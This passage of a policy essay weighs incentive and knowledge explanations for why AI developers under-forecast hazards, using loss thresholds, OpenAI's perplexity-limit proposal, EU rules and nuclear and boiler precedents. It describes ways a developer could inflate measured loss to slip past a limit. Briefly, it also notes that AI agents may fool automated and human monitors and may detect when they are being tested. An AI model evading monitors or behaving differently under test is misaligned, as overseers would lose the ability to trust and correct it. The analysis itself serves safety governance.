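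Secrecy also makes outsiders worse at forecasting. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The change was much harder to see in released models than in unreleased ones, whose scores only Anthropic had. The outsiders' surprise therefore only partly supports the epistemic explanation. They had no product to protect, but they lacked knowledge partly because Anthropic had an incentive not to share it.

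### Reasons a developer might want to know

A developer can lose much more from a hazard than a court would make it pay, partly because incidents disrupt its own work. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing reinforcement learning after a series of incidents, and Gioino reports that in September 2026 OpenAI paused training for the second time in three months. Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on computing, so a slowdown that left a tenth of its capacity idle for a week would cost about $77 million, more than the safeguards in the example. The companies therefore had a good commercial reason to foresee these incidents but did not, which supports the epistemic explanation. They may also have underestimated beforehand how much the incidents would cost.

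Reputation works in a similar way, since customers may leave a company after an accident even if nobody sues. In the example, the developer's total loss has to reach only 10% of the harm for a perfect forecast to have its full value. But concern for reputation can also discourage a company from putting a forecast in writing, because after an accident, a company that predicted the harm and released the model anyway looks worse than one that never tried to predict it.

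Some of the pressure comes from inside the companies. According to Gioino, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Anthropic's founders helped write a paper in September 2026 warning that AI could soon speed up its own development. People that senior can have a forecast made if they want one. But Cotra points out that employees stand to gain much more from moving fast than outside scientists do, and expects outsiders to balance safety and speed differently.

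Developers also pay for research on hazards. OpenAI's staff studied overoptimisation and reward-seeking, and Anthropic's studied rare misuse. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company gave METR employee-like access because it wants to be accountable for its decisions but cannot publish everything, since some information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious users. A company with nothing to gain from knowing about hazards would do none of this. These examples are still consistent with Arrow's theory, which predicts that companies will do too little of this research, not that they will do none. Most of the developers' published work on hazards concerns failures in existing models, and a forecast made before training is the kind most likely to give a company reason to delay or cancel a run it wants to make.

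## Loss and compute as triggers for safety measures

A government or a group of companies can set a level of compute or loss at which a developer must run extra tests, add safeguards or stop. Developers can work out both numbers before a training run, so they know whether the next model will reach that level, even if nobody can predict which dangerous abilities it will have. Compute thresholds came first, and OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using loss in November 2026.

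### Compute thresholds and effective compute

Lawmakers chose compute because a developer can calculate it from the plan for a run. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP could pose a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. It must also test the model and reduce the risks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, including compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

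A fixed compute threshold is weak because the same compute produces a better model each year. Patel and Han's estimates imply that better text and better model designs together cut the compute needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of about 44 between 2019 and 2025. If that held for large models, 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2025 would reach the same score as 10²⁶ FLOP in 2019. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, often far less, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). These models included some that advanced the frontier. If McCandlish's figure covers all of their training, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would miss some of the strongest models in the world.

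Anthropic's policy addressed this problem with "effective compute", which is roughly the compute that an older training recipe would have needed to produce an equally good model. If a new recipe needs only 10²⁶ FLOP to reach the loss that the old one reached with 4 × 10²⁶, switching to it at 10²⁶ FLOP raises effective compute fourfold without changing actual compute. A fourfold rise lowers the part of the loss above E by about 22%, according to the re-fitted Chinchilla formula.

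The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for tests of dangerous abilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools. Version 2, a year later, kept the factor of four and lengthened the interval to six months. Version 3, in February 2026, switched to a schedule of risk reports every three to six months. A schedule ensures regular reviews of risk, but does not by itself tie those reviews to how much stronger the next model will be.

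### OpenAI's proposal

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and argued that developers should use loss to set shared safety standards. The table gives the approximate values from *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) and the typical probability that each loss implies for the correct token.

| Point on OpenAI's scale | Loss on OpenAI's code | Typical probability of the right token |
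|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

Pachocki associated each level with what users could do with the models. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Pachocki linked GPT-3.5's level, for example, to fluent conversation and the first ChatGPT. For the range from 0.68 to 0.70, however, Pachocki wrote "I don't know what those capabilities will be", and added that OpenAI might not be testing for them. Pachocki also expected the main methods of checking a model's alignment to get worse, and models to get better at detecting when someone is testing them.

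Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central passage of Pachocki's proposal. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The proposal did not set a number for the first limit, and three people associated with OpenAI quickly replied to critics that it was not yet a specific plan.

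Unlike a compute threshold, a loss limit accounts for better data and algorithms, and a developer can still forecast loss from small models before paying for the run. According to Lorica, loss has also remained useful as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. But the forecast would have to be very accurate. The range from 0.68 to 0.70 is 0.02 wide, and in the earlier invented example of a loss forecast, small mistakes in the fitted curve caused errors of 0.025 and 0.057 at 10,000 times the compute. A developer who wanted to stop just short of a limit would need to leave a margin or extrapolate over a shorter distance.

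### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster in 2026

How soon developers would reach such a limit depends on which trend continues. METR's Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data, one falling by 0.022 a year and the other by 0.156, which meet in February 2026. A developer would get from 0.76 to Pachocki's range in five to six months at the faster rate and in about three years at the slower one. The faster rate is about seven times the slower one in this fit, but METR puts the ratio between four and ten depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

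The break may have a fairly ordinary cause. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI made nearly all its progress in that period through post-training, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and could apply two years of accumulated research at once, along with computing capacity it had been unable to use. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had similarly described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming together. Outside estimates put a very large training run at three to four months, so there was time for more than one step up before GPT-6.2 Astra.

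If gw is right, part of the drop is a one-off, and the rate should slow once OpenAI has used up its backlog. Anthropic's data fit this account reasonably well. Its loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was flat, so Anthropic had less to catch up on. But Pachocki thinks a similar burst of pretraining advances could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries.

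The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but grants that it is possible, since OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out code set is small. Ord also objects that recent models train more heavily on code, which would lower their loss on code without making them much better at anything else. Ivanov's study of open-weight models, described below, somewhat weakens this objection because its results were nearly the same with web text as with code.

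### Ability without lower loss

The more basic problem is that a model can become much more capable without predicting text any better. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised this in a reply on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve and said he was eager to work on shared measures. He calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The curve includes an example of capability rising as loss falls. It ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and the November model has a much lower loss and a clearly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model.

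Kaplan thinks, though, that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It misses much of what makes models capable, since large-scale reinforcement learning at Anthropic greatly raised capability scores but left loss almost unchanged. A limit on loss would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and they could use the waiting time to look for better ways to train.

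The gap of 22 points in capability score between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss, gives an idea of the size of the problem. If those scores are on the Epoch Capabilities Index, as their size suggests, the gap equals about 16 months of progress at the frontier's average rate of 16.6 points a year. (The index, from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale.)

Loss and capability scores also sped up at different times. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best score on the index to April 2024, in the middle of the period when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. When the loss began to fall quickly in 2026, neither this index nor METR's own showed a matching change in trend. Techkoll summarises a possible explanation from Megan Kinniment and two colleagues at METR. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time,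 but in a benchmark the model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, so a model that makes better use of those tokens gets a higher score at the same loss. If OpenAI improved its models' use of reasoning tokens in some years and pretraining in others, capability scores could rise steadily while loss fell in steps.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), adds that the acceleration in 2024 was really OpenAI's alone. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor of about two in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects that both companies were seeing the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, which reached Anthropic later. If so, the two clearest accelerations in ability came from a part of training that a loss limit would not touch.

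### How much a limit would slow progress

Vladimir Ivanov estimated how much of recent progress would have continued under a cap on loss. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, used 19 reasoning models with published weights, from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, that came out between January 2025 and July 2026. For each one, Ivanov measured the loss of the base model on text written after every model's training data ended, then fitted

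capability score = a + b × (loss of base model) + c × (release date)

The constant c is the yearly gain among models whose base models predict text equally well. It was 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), or 52% (interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year that the best open-weight models gained. Over two years, a cap would have reduced their gain from about 27 points to about 14.

The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in the scores, and the result did not depend much on the kind of text. But Ivanov is unsure whether it carries over to the leading closed models, and it describes a period with no cap. Under a cap, developers would move money and staff from pretraining to post-training, and the remaining half of progress would probably speed up. Ivanov therefore treats a halving as the most a cap could achieve. However, post-training may eventually run out of gains that a fixed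 base model can support, and nobody knows how far away that point is.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider a simple version of the limit, in which companies train no model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They work at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. They think it is plausible that today's base models are already good enough that post-training alone could turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit.

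Larsen and colleagues also worry that, while a limit is in force, researchers could go on finding better pretraining algorithms and testing them on small models. If a company later breaks the limit, or the industry relaxes it, the next large run can apply all these discoveries at once, much as gw thinks OpenAI did in 2026. Someone could also steal the discoveries. Even so, Larsen and colleagues conclude that the limit would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing AI. It would gain time, and the industry could amend the standard later. They would support it much more strongly if it also restricted research on pretraining algorithms.

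### Comparing models with different tokenizers

Developers can share a limit only if they measure the same thing. This is difficult with loss, which is usually averaged per token, because each company splits text into tokens with its own tokenizer. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a whole file of code, and the negative logarithm of that probability is 760. If one company's tokenizer splits the file into 1,000 tokens, its model has a loss of 0.76. If the other's splits it into 1,300, its model has a loss of 0.58, well past Pachocki's range, although it predicts the file no better.

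Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any fixed limit. Davidmanheim adds that people making a good-faith effort to reach a common rule would not leave others to explain why it needs adjusting.

The adjustment is easy. If the file contains 4,000 bytes, both models have a loss of 0.19 per byte. Ivanov used a similar correction. Without one, even a single company's curve can be misleading if the company changes its tokenizer. OpenAI did so between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and some readers worry that the published chart does not correct for this. If the new tokenizer used 5% fewer tokens for the same code, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. That would hide more than two years of progress at the slower rate and could make the flat part of the curve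 look flatter than it was.

Correcting for tokens doesn't remove differences in the test text. OpenAI tested on its private code and Anthropic on other data, so nobody can compare the two published curves directly. A shared test set would solve this, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could assemble one fairly easily.

### Gaming the measure

Developers normally want a low loss, but under a limit on loss, a developer that wanted to continue would have a reason to make its loss look high, which is much easier than lowering it. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every word containing a Z, so its loss is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

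A developer could also inflate the measured loss less noticeably. To raise it from 0.68 to 0.76, the developer could train the model to give the right token about 3,000 times less probability than it should for one token in 100. The natural logarithm of 3,000 is about 8, so this would add about 0.08 to the average. If those tokens were, say, an unusual style of indentation, users might never notice.

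An auditor could look for such tricks in the training code and data, or train the model briefly on ordinary text and see whether its loss suddenly drops. The second check would probably expose the indentation trick, because the model has lost little real capability. Cases where the developer has an innocent reason for what it did are harder. A company might train its model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in missing words, and the model's loss on the next token could then make it look less capable than it is.

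Loss can also be misleading for a model that nobody has tampered with. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one, because perplexity also depends on confidence. For example, a cautious model might give the right token a probability of 0.6 in 80% of cases and 0.2 in the rest, when it prefers another token. Its loss is 0.73. A bolder model might give the right token 0.95 in 90% of cases and 0.001 in the rest, for a loss of 0.74. The bolder model is right more often, but a limit on loss would treat the two as equal.

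Even so, loss is not unusually easy to manipulate compared with the alternatives. Davidmanheim considers it harder to game than most other plausible measures, and on this point Larsen and colleagues prefer it to a rule that has a company write its own argument that a model is safe. However, a limit would depend on either trust between competitors or auditors with access to their training code, and Pachocki's proposal does not name a judge.

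### Limits and the two explanations

The episode is evidence against a simple version of the incentive explanation, in which companies never give up anything valuable for safety. Pachocki wrote that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this. Anthropic followed twelve days later, although only a month earlier it had redacted most of METR's key evidence to avoid helping other developers.

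However, a company gives up far less by publishing a curve than by cancelling a training run. The proposal has not yet required any company to give up a model it wanted to build, because it leaves the number, the milestone and the judge undecided. A common limit would at least reduce the competitive disadvantage of stopping, because rivals would have to stop too. If the incentive explanation is right, companies will be slow to agree on a number low enough to bind them soon. The coming months should provide some evidence.

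The case is stronger evidence for the epistemic explanation. OpenAI had years of internal loss data and an obvious reason to want to predict its next models' abilities, but its chief scientist could forecast only roughly where large changes would come, not what they would be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development whom Mowshowitz quotes, said more harshly that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. To forecast hazards from loss, researchers would have to measure dangerous abilities in many models at each level of loss, and repeat the measurements with different kinds of post-training. O’Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, would base limits on tests of what a model does in an isolated environment, such as whether it respects its access restrictions, instead of using loss as a proxy. But a developer can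 run those tests only after at least partly training the model.

A loss limit is in effect a precaution for people who cannot predict the hazard. Like installing safeguards on every model when nobody knows which one will be dangerous, it makes sense but will cause some unnecessary delay. The limit is also hard to lift when people cannot predict the hazard. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, objects that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, even if it is. Better monitoring would help, but a developer would still have to decide whether it was good enough for a model with unforeseen abilities.

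## When hazard prediction is required or rewarded

If developers neglect hazards because predicting them isn't profitable, they should predict more once a regulator requires it or a prediction saves them money. Nuclear operators went through such a change, and steam boiler insurers had a financial reason from the start to predict explosions. AI developers have had comparable rules only since 2025, and the European Union could not enforce its rules until August 2026, so most of the evidence must come from older industries.

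### A small fault tree

Nuclear engineers forecast accidents with probabilistic risk assessment. They list the events that could start an accident, such as a leaking pipe, and determine what would follow depending on which safety systems work. For each safety system, they draw a fault tree, which traces the system's failure back to combinations of broken parts and human mistakes.

Suppose a reactor has two emergency cooling pumps, and either one is enough. Each fails to start 1 time in 100, and both depend on a power supply that fails 1 time in 1,000. In 5% of the cases where one pump fails, the same cause, such as a technician leaving both valves shut, disables the other.

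| How cooling fails | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The power supply fails | | 0.0010 |
| One cause disables both pumps | 0.01 × 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| The pumps fail separately | 0.01 × 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Total | | 0.0016 |

If a leak that needs these pumps happens once in 300 years of operation, the reactor will have a leak without cooling about once in 190,000 years. A third pump on the same power supply would hardly help, since the supply accounts for most of the risk.

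The operator can use the same tree to save money. Suppose one pump needs a week of repairs and the operator wants to keep the reactor running. During that week, the chance that cooling fails when needed rises to 0.011, but the yearly average rises only from 0.0016 to 0.0018, which adds about 0.6 accidents per million years. Shutting down a 1,000-megawatt reactor for the week would improve safety very little and lose about $5 million in revenue, at $30 per megawatt-hour.

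### From the Reactor Safety Study to the 1995 policy

The US Atomic Energy Commission began the first full assessment in 1972, partly because Congress would soon have to decide whether to renew the law that capped the industry's liability for an accident at $560 million. A team led by the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen published the result in 1975 as the Reactor Safety Study. It examined two reactors and estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. It also found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that regulators had focused on.

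In 1978 a review panel praised the method but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over from the earlier agency, announced in January 1979 that it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable. Two months later a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the resulting small leak and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made a similar mistake in 1977, when the same type of valve stuck, but noticed in time. The industry had not acted enough on either the general forecast or this near miss.

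The accident showed operators how much they could lose, since the clean-up alone cost about $1 billion. Several companies then commissioned assessments of their own plants. Most of the others waited until 1988, when the NRC asked every operator to search its plant for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident. By the mid-1990s, nearly all of them had done a probabilistic assessment.

The NRC then called for wider use of the method in its 1995 policy statement. The method was to be used in all regulatory matters, as far as the available techniques and data allowed, including to remove requirements that were stricter than necessary. Under guidance issued in 1998, the NRC would generally consider a change to a plant if the change added less than one case of core damage per million years. The pump repair in the example would meet that condition.

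Under the standard rules, reactor operators had to inspect about a quarter of the welds in the main cooling pipes every ten years, which took time during outages and exposed workers to radiation. One risk-based method requires inspections of a quarter of the high-risk welds, a tenth of the medium-risk ones and none of the low-risk ones. For a plant with 40 high-risk, 160 medium-risk and 200 low-risk welds, inspections would fall from 100 to 26. Operators of most US reactors adopted a risk-based programme of some kind over the following decade.

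Savings did not always come so quickly. In 2004 the NRC offered to relax special requirements for equipment that contributes little to safety, but it did not approve the first application, from the Vogtle plant in Georgia, until 2014. Operators first had to spend heavily on improving their risk assessments, without being sure the NRC would accept them.

This history supports the incentive explanation. The 1988 request got most plants to produce an assessment, and the later savings gave operators a reason to use and improve it. It's hard to say how much the savings mattered, because the NRC offered them to every plant at once and competition in electricity markets was pushing operators to cut costs in the same years.

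If a low calculated risk saves an operator money, the operator has an incentive to produce one. By 2011, five cores had melted in about 14,500 reactor-years worldwide, or one in 2,900, seven times the rate estimated in the 1975 study. The comparison is rough because the reactors had different designs, and three of the five melted at Fukushima after one tsunami. But fault trees that treat failures as independent underestimate the risk of a single event disabling several reactors.

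### Insurers who inspected boilers

Insurance can provide a more direct incentive, because the insurer pays when its forecast is wrong. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured and could refuse to cover a dangerous one. Its inspectors were in effect making hazard predictions, and the physics was simple enough for a formula. A cylindrical boiler bursts at a pressure of roughly

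P = 2tSe/D

where t is the thickness of the plate, S the strength of the metal, e the strength of the riveted seam as a fraction of the plate's, and D the diameter. A boiler 60 inches across, with plates three-eighths of an inch thick, metal that withstands 50,000 pounds per square inch and seams 70% as strong as the plate, would burst at about 440 pounds per square inch. With a safety factor of five, its owner could run it at 88. If corrosion had thinned the plates to a quarter of an inch, the safe pressure would be 58. An inspector could discover that before an explosion by measuring the plate.

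The evidence that this prevented explosions is suggestive but weak. Hartford's magazine, *The Locomotive*, counted about 170 explosions and 260 deaths in the United States in 1880, and about 530 explosions and 280 deaths in 1910. Steam power in American factories grew from about 2.2 million to 14 million horsepower over roughly the same period, so deaths per horsepower fell by about five-sixths.

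That calculation overstates what the insurers achieved. The death counts include people killed by locomotive boilers and other boilers outside factories, but the horsepower figures exclude those boilers. *The Locomotive* relied heavily on newspaper reports, and its coverage of minor failures probably changed. Over the same decades, steel replaced iron, designs improved, and in 1907 Massachusetts began to write detailed rules for boilers. The totals also mix insured and uninsured boilers. Even a comparison between those two groups would favour insurance, because insurers could refuse to cover the worst boilers.

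Boiler insurance is therefore better evidence of how insurers behaved than of whether inspections prevented explosions. A company that had to pay for explosions hired people to look for the conditions that cause them. It could do this profitably because inspections were cheap and the formula already existed.

### Forecasts under the European code

The nearest equivalent in AI to the NRC's 1988 request is a voluntary code that companies can follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), requires a company to define measurable tiers of model ability for each major risk, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The company must then estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. It may give a range of dates or a probability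 distribution, and it must explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

A company that already has the test results could make an estimate of this kind in an afternoon. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies, includes a section for these timelines and suggests a tier for hacking. A model reaches this tier when it succeeds half the time on challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Suppose a company's best model can solve two-hour challenges at that rate, and this length has been doubling every four to nine months. Two more doublings would bring the model to the tier in 8 to 18 months, though the forecast could be wrong.

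The chapter asks for other kinds of prediction too, most of them loosely defined.

| Subject | What the company provides | How much freedom it has |
|---|---|---|
| Next risk tier | An estimate of when a model will exceed the current tier | The range can be wide |
| Future models | How they may differ in abilities and tendencies, with development plans for six months | A high-level description is enough |
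| Harm from a model | Its probability and severity | A word such as "moderate" is acceptable |
| General trends | Forecasts of compute, data and algorithmic efficiency | Optional |

Companies can also use forecasts made jointly with competitors. This helps with the problem Arrow described, since no company has to pay alone for a method that the others could copy. But none of the duties requires a developer to use small models to predict dangerous abilities before a large training run, as OpenAI did for performance on programming problems in 2023. The duties also don't require a company to check how accurate its old timelines were.

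The incentives to be accurate are mixed. A company that foresees a risk soon becoming unacceptable has to act before it proceeds, so an honest forecast can lead to expensive safeguards or a delay. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a model developer's worldwide turnover, or $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion. The threat of a fine gives developers a much stronger reason to file an estimate than to make it accurate, because the code sets no penalty for a forecast that turns out wrong.

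Most of the leading American developers accepted these terms. The European Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as France's Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that companies that don't sign still have to show by other means that they comply with the law. Signing therefore brings some reward, but that reward doesn't depend on how well a company forecasts.

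### What has appeared so far

If any signatory has published a dated estimate under the code, it has attracted little notice. Signatories may have made estimates without publishing them. Companies must give the EU's AI Office their full safety frameworks, but the code requires them to publish only summaries, and only where these are needed to assess or reduce the risks. Companies can also remove sensitive commercial information, which is likely to include the expected date of a much stronger model.

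In June 2025, before the code was finished, OpenAI said publicly that it expected upcoming models to reach its "High" threshold for biology. The next month it treated its new ChatGPT agent as having done so. The forecast gave useful warning, early enough to prepare safeguards, but it had no probability attached, and OpenAI itself decided whether the model had reached the threshold. The company said it was acting as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause serious biological harm, so the episode is little help in judging the forecast's accuracy.

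Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself and request corrections (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for companies whose models pose systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

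Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent safety incidents, including how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Most of these questions are about incidents that have already happened. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* is the public summary of a July meeting between the AI Office and the signatories. It likewise describes a discussion of monitoring models after release and does not mention timelines.

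The estimates will be difficult to check even if the Commission asks for them. Martino Lena points out that companies partly define for themselves what counts as safe, which tests are conclusive and when to stop testing. A company that chooses its own tiers can choose ones whose dates are easy to predict, or change the test before the date arrives. Uuk summarises an open letter whose signatories object that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results.

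California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less. Large developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they set thresholds for dangerous abilities and assess whether a model has reached them. The passage METR quotes concerns whether a model has such abilities, and the law does not require developers to estimate when a future model will have them. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major developer to publish its compliance plan. Its announcement lists tiers, tests, safeguards and responses to incidents, and does not mention forecasts.

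SB 53 is also a weak test of incentives because it mostly requires what developers were already doing. Anthropic describes the law as formalising what responsible companies already did, and sees its main benefit as stopping them from quietly dropping those practices under competitive pressure. Keeping existing practices in place may be valuable, but it cannot show whether developers would start predicting hazards if a law required them to.

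### How far the comparison goes

Reactors and boilers had known ways of failing. Rasmussen's team could take failure rates for pumps and valves from other power stations and industries, and engineers had already used fault trees on missiles in the 1960s. Boiler inspectors could measure a plate and calculate its strength. The money spent on prediction in both industries mostly went to predictions that were already possible. Nobody has a table of failure rates for the parts of a neural network, or a formula for calculating the probability of deception from its weights.

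Fault trees suit the safeguards around a model better than the model itself. If an automated monitor misses 1 data theft in 100 and a human reviewer misses 1 in 10, both will miss 1 in 1,000, provided their mistakes are unrelated. That estimate could be far too optimistic for an AI agent trying to avoid detection because, unlike a faulty machine part, the agent may find messages that fool both.

The older cases therefore support the claim that companies will predict hazards when they have a workable method and a reason to use it. They provide less evidence about whether a strong enough reason would produce a method where none exists. Nuclear power is somewhat encouraging, since the NRC and the industry spent years after Three Mile Island improving their data on human error and shared causes of failure, but they were refining a method that already worked for simpler faults.

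The AI Office could soon have better evidence. If companies say they are 80% confident in their ranges, about eight out of ten actual dates should fall inside them. If only four out of ten did, the odds against that happening by chance would be more than 100 to 1, assuming the forecasts were independent. In practice they would not be, because one unexpected advance could make several companies wrong at once, so the office would need results from several years.

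If companies' estimates are accurate and become narrower once regulators start asking for them, that would favour the incentive explanation, especially if companies also begin testing their small models for dangerous abilities. If companies spend heavily over a long period and their estimates still span several years, or are narrow but repeatedly wrong, that would favour the epistemic explanation. Vague estimates with little work behind them would show only that companies had done the minimum the code required.

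Regulators could also copy the NRC's 1995 approach and reward accuracy. The code already excuses companies from some six-monthly updates for models that are similar to, or safer than, ones already judged safe. The AI Office could offer similar relief to a developer that, before training its next model, registers a forecast of the model's score on an outside test of hacking or biology that proves accurate. The outside test matters because a developer that chose its own could pick one whose score was easy to predict.
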